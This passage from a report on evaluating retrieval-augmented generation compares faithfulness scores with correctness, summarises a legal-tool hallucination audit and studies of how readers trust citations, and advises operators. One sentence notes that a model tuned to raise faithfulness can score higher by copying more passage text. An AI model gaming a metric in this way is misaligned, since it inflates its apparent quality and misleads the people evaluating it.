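| GPT-4, comparing meanings | 92.9% | 62.0% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, comparing meanings | 95.9% | 60.6% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Mixtral, comparing meanings | 95.2% | 53.1% | 36.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

Across all eight systems, relevant noise made up 26.2% to 36.5% of claims and hallucination made up 3.3% to 9.8%. Relevant noise was at least three times as common as hallucination in each system. Some of the relevant noise was harmless extra information, so the ratio for real errors is unknown.

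Faithfulness was a poor guide to which system was best. GPT-4 with word matching had the lowest faithfulness of the eight systems but the second-highest precision. Mixtral with the better search method had the second-highest faithfulness but the third-lowest precision.

Better search raised faithfulness and reduced hallucination for all four models, but it also increased relevant noise in each. For GPT-4, faithfulness rose by five points and precision by one. The change was still worthwhile, because GPT-4's answers also covered more of the reference answer (53.0% of its claims, up from 49.7%). In another experiment, explicitly prompting for faithful, noise-free answers raised faithfulness from 92.2% to 93.6%, but noise also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly reports that, in some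 settings, the right passage reached the context more often but the answers matched the reference answers less well. The study suggests that the additional text distracted the model or competed with the evidence it needed.

Ru and colleagues also had annotators judge which answer was more correct in each of 280 pairs. The Ragas faithfulness score had a correlation of only 0.08 with these judgements, compared with 0.50 for RAGChecker's own measure and 0.64 between two annotators. Es and colleagues had found that the Ragas score matched human judgements of faithfulness 95% of the time, so it may be a good measure of faithfulness but a poor measure of correctness.

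The comparison probably favours RAGChecker somewhat, because the annotators read critiques that GPT-4 had written by comparing each answer with the reference. The four language models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably make fewer errors of every kind, so the 2024 error rates are a poor estimate of today's.

### An audit of legal research tools

Experts can grade commercial products' answers by hand. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three RAG tools sold to American lawyers. The tools' makers had advertised that retrieval avoided or nearly eliminated hallucination. The researchers publicly registered 202 questions before the tests, so they couldn't pick ones they already knew the tools would fail. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asking for simple facts about cases, and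 22 containing a false premise. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024.

They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any factual error. They called a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that didn't support it or didn't apply. One of their examples correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They marked an answer incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no citation for its main points.

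| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate across all answers, but a complete answer from Lexis+ AI is more likely to be reliable. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of the answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool.

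Several of the published examples are errors built from real sources. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the court's opinion was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited a real case, but left out that the court in that case had struck the ban down. In an exchange outside the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and it returned a real case by a different judge.

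The incorrect and misgrounded categories do not separate misused sources from invented material. The researchers graded citations only for correct answers, so an answer is labeled incorrect whether the tool invented a rule or misread a real case. Their standard for grounding is also stricter than faithfulness. An answer that accurately reports a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction is faithful to the context but misgrounded as legal research.

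Their analysis of causes comes closer to measuring how common these errors are. They compared the answers with the lists of retrieved documents and judged that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool, or about one in five of all its answers. In many of these cases, the tool had found relevant documents but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. For Lexis+ AI, the most common causes were poor retrieval (47%) and sources that did not apply to the question (38%). A hallucinated answer could have more than one cause.

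Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study by its researchers, argues that misgrounded answers may be more harmful than invented cases. A lawyer can often expose an invented case by looking it up. If the case is real, the lawyer has to read it, understand the ruling and check that no later court has overturned it.

The questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues do not present their results as rates for ordinary legal work. Another grader relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time, so some labels are debatable. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool after the tests. The 7.8% rate of wrong-subject errors in a deployed clinical system is a more direct measure of one kind of error built from correct source material, but it covers only one system.

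### What gets past the detector

To work out what a passing score is worth, an operator has to combine the rate of each kind of error with the share of it that the detector catches. The following numbers are invented. A system gives 1,000 answers, of which 880 are right, 80 contain source-built errors and 40 contain fabrications. The detector flags 5% of the right answers, 10% of the source-built errors and 90% of the fabrications:

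| Kind of answer | Answers | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 880 | 44 | 836 |
| Source-built error | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Fabrication | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 88 | 912 |

Before the check, 12% of the answers were wrong. Of the 912 that passed, 76 (8.3%) were wrong, and 72 of those were built from correct source material.

A pass is strong evidence against fabrication. There are 22 right answers for every fabrication before the check, and 209 among the answers that pass. A pass is almost no evidence against a source-built error, because the ratio of right answers to those errors rises only from 11 to 11.6. If the detector flagged source-built errors at the same 5% rate as right answers, the ratio would stay at 11. The two rates are the same when the detector doesn't receive the question and every wrong reply would have been right for another user.

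The detector already catches 90% of fabrications, and catching the rest would barely help: 72 of the 908 passing answers would still be wrong, or 7.9%. If it instead caught half of the errors built from correct source material and still 90% of fabrications, 44 of 880 passing answers would be wrong, or 5%.

The share of passing answers that are wrong depends on the mix of errors as well as on the detector. Suppose the system still gives 120 wrong answers, but 100 are fabrications and only 20 are source-built. The same detector would then pass 864 answers, and 28 of them (3.2%) would be wrong. An operator who knows only the detector's benchmark score and the system's overall error rate therefore can't tell how many passing answers are wrong.

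### Whether readers trust the sources or open them

The 76 wrong answers would do less harm if readers checked them. Several experiments suggest that people tend to trust an answer more when they can see its sources, but that few people open the sources.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did, and random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Participants checked a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, even though just hovering over the number to see the web address counted as checking. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, possibly because people check answers they already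 doubt.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 4,927 American adults rated answers collected from Google's AI Overviews, some with added reference links. Broken or invented links increased trust and willingness to share the answer about as much as valid ones did. The random citations in the smaller experiment may have been easier to notice because their addresses often had nothing to do with the question.

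Scores and confidence labels have less consistent effects. Li and Aral coloured parts of some answers to show how certain the model was, and this lowered trust even when the colours indicated high certainty. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed each of 5,151 American adults one right or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Participants who also saw a confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when it indicated high confidence and 3.62 when it indicated low confidence. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount. The researchers found no sign that the indicator's effect depended on whether the answer was right, so high confidence made wrong answers look more accurate too.

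All of these effects were small, and none of the three experiments showed participants a faithfulness score. Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight people suggest how such a score might be misread. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. A reader with that view would be least likely to look up the refund passage when the score was high.

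People seem to check AI answers less often than they say they do. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% reported verifying answers at least some of the time, though not always. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without an overview. The researchers counted only the first three cited sources and collected the overviews the following month, so they probably missed some clicks. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking.

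Readers seldom open sources, even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, whose references drew the most attention, the students clicked a reference only about 12% of the time and hovered over one about 22% of the time. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the larger studies.

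If users opened a source for a random 1% of the 912 passing answers, they would check about nine, and on average fewer than one of those would be wrong. Users may check suspicious answers more often, but an answer made of real names and numbers from a real page gives them little reason to be suspicious.

### What the score is good for

A faithfulness score does not need a reference answer, so a system can check every reply as it writes it, including replies to new questions. In the 1,000-answer example, the check reduced the fabrications users would see from 40 to four. That is a large benefit, especially where one invented dose or court case could do serious harm. If a reply passes, the user also has a page to read, and in the refund case that page contains the right answer.

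In some systems, faithful answers are usually correct. If the company had a separate page for each kind of customer and retrieval reliably returned only the right one, the model would have no other customer's deadline to copy. Most wrong answers would then be invented or contradict the page, and a good faithfulness check could catch them. A page covering all three kinds of customer gives the model more ways to be faithful but wrong. Operators can therefore make the score more informative by splitting documents by subject, as long as each piece still names its subject.

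The faithfulness score is more misleading when a team uses it to compare systems. In the 2024 tests, Llama 3 70B had the highest faithfulness score and was a reasonable choice, with a precision of 60.6%. But a team choosing between the Mixtral and GPT-4 systems by faithfulness would have picked Mixtral, whose precision was about nine points lower. Training a model or tuning a prompt to raise faithfulness has a similar risk, since a model can score higher by copying more of the passages.

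A customer who sees "97% supported" beside a refund deadline will probably think the deadline is right, although researchers who define faithfulness carefully don't intend the score to measure correctness. A label such as "matches the cited page" would be more accurate, though the interviews suggest that some people would still misunderstand it.

### What operators can add

An operator can collect a few hundred real questions, write reference answers, and rerun the test whenever the model or the documents change. Graders should record whether each wrong answer was invented or came from the source, since the calculation above depends on the mix. They should also mark true additions to the source material as harmless, since the automatic count does not. With 500 questions and a true error rate of 8%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is precise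 enough to notice a serious problem but not to compare two similar systems. The questions should include some that involve difficult source material, such as pages that cover several products or rules that changed last month.

A question-aware check should supplement the faithfulness check. It gives a judge the answer prompt and tests whether the evidence fits the subject, date and place in the question. Suppose it catches half of the 76 wrong answers that passed the faithfulness detector but also flags 5% of the right ones. About 832 answers would remain, of which 38, or 4.6%, would be wrong, and about 42 right answers would be held back.

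When an answer is flagged, the system can decline to answer, pass the question to a person or ask the user for a missing detail. In the refund case, asking "Which kind of customer are you?" may be more useful than refusing. Declining makes a system less useful (62% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete), and it doesn't make the remaining answers reliable if the system declines the wrong questions. A system that abstains only when the faithfulness score is low would mostly withhold fabrications and still give the customer the wrong deadline.

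Reviewers should read a random sample of the answers that passed as well as those the detector flagged. In the invented example, a team that reviewed only the 88 flagged answers would find 36 fabrications and 8 source-built errors. It would conclude that fabrication was the main problem, although source-built errors are twice as common overall. A random sample of 200 passing answers would contain about 17 wrong ones, about 16 of them source-built.

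Reviewers need the question and the full retrieved passages, and sometimes sources that the system didn't retrieve. Without these, they can miss outdated pages and misleading omissions like those Wong and colleagues found in medical search. Reviewing is slow. Paul Weiss, a large law firm, spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product without developing "hard metrics", according to Stanford HAI, because checking the output took so much effort that any time saved was difficult to measure. An operator with less time can review more of the answers where a mistake would be serious, such as drug doses and legal deadlines, and fewer of the rest. Estimating the overall error rate then requires inverse probability weighting, as in the drug study by Caruzzo and colleagues.
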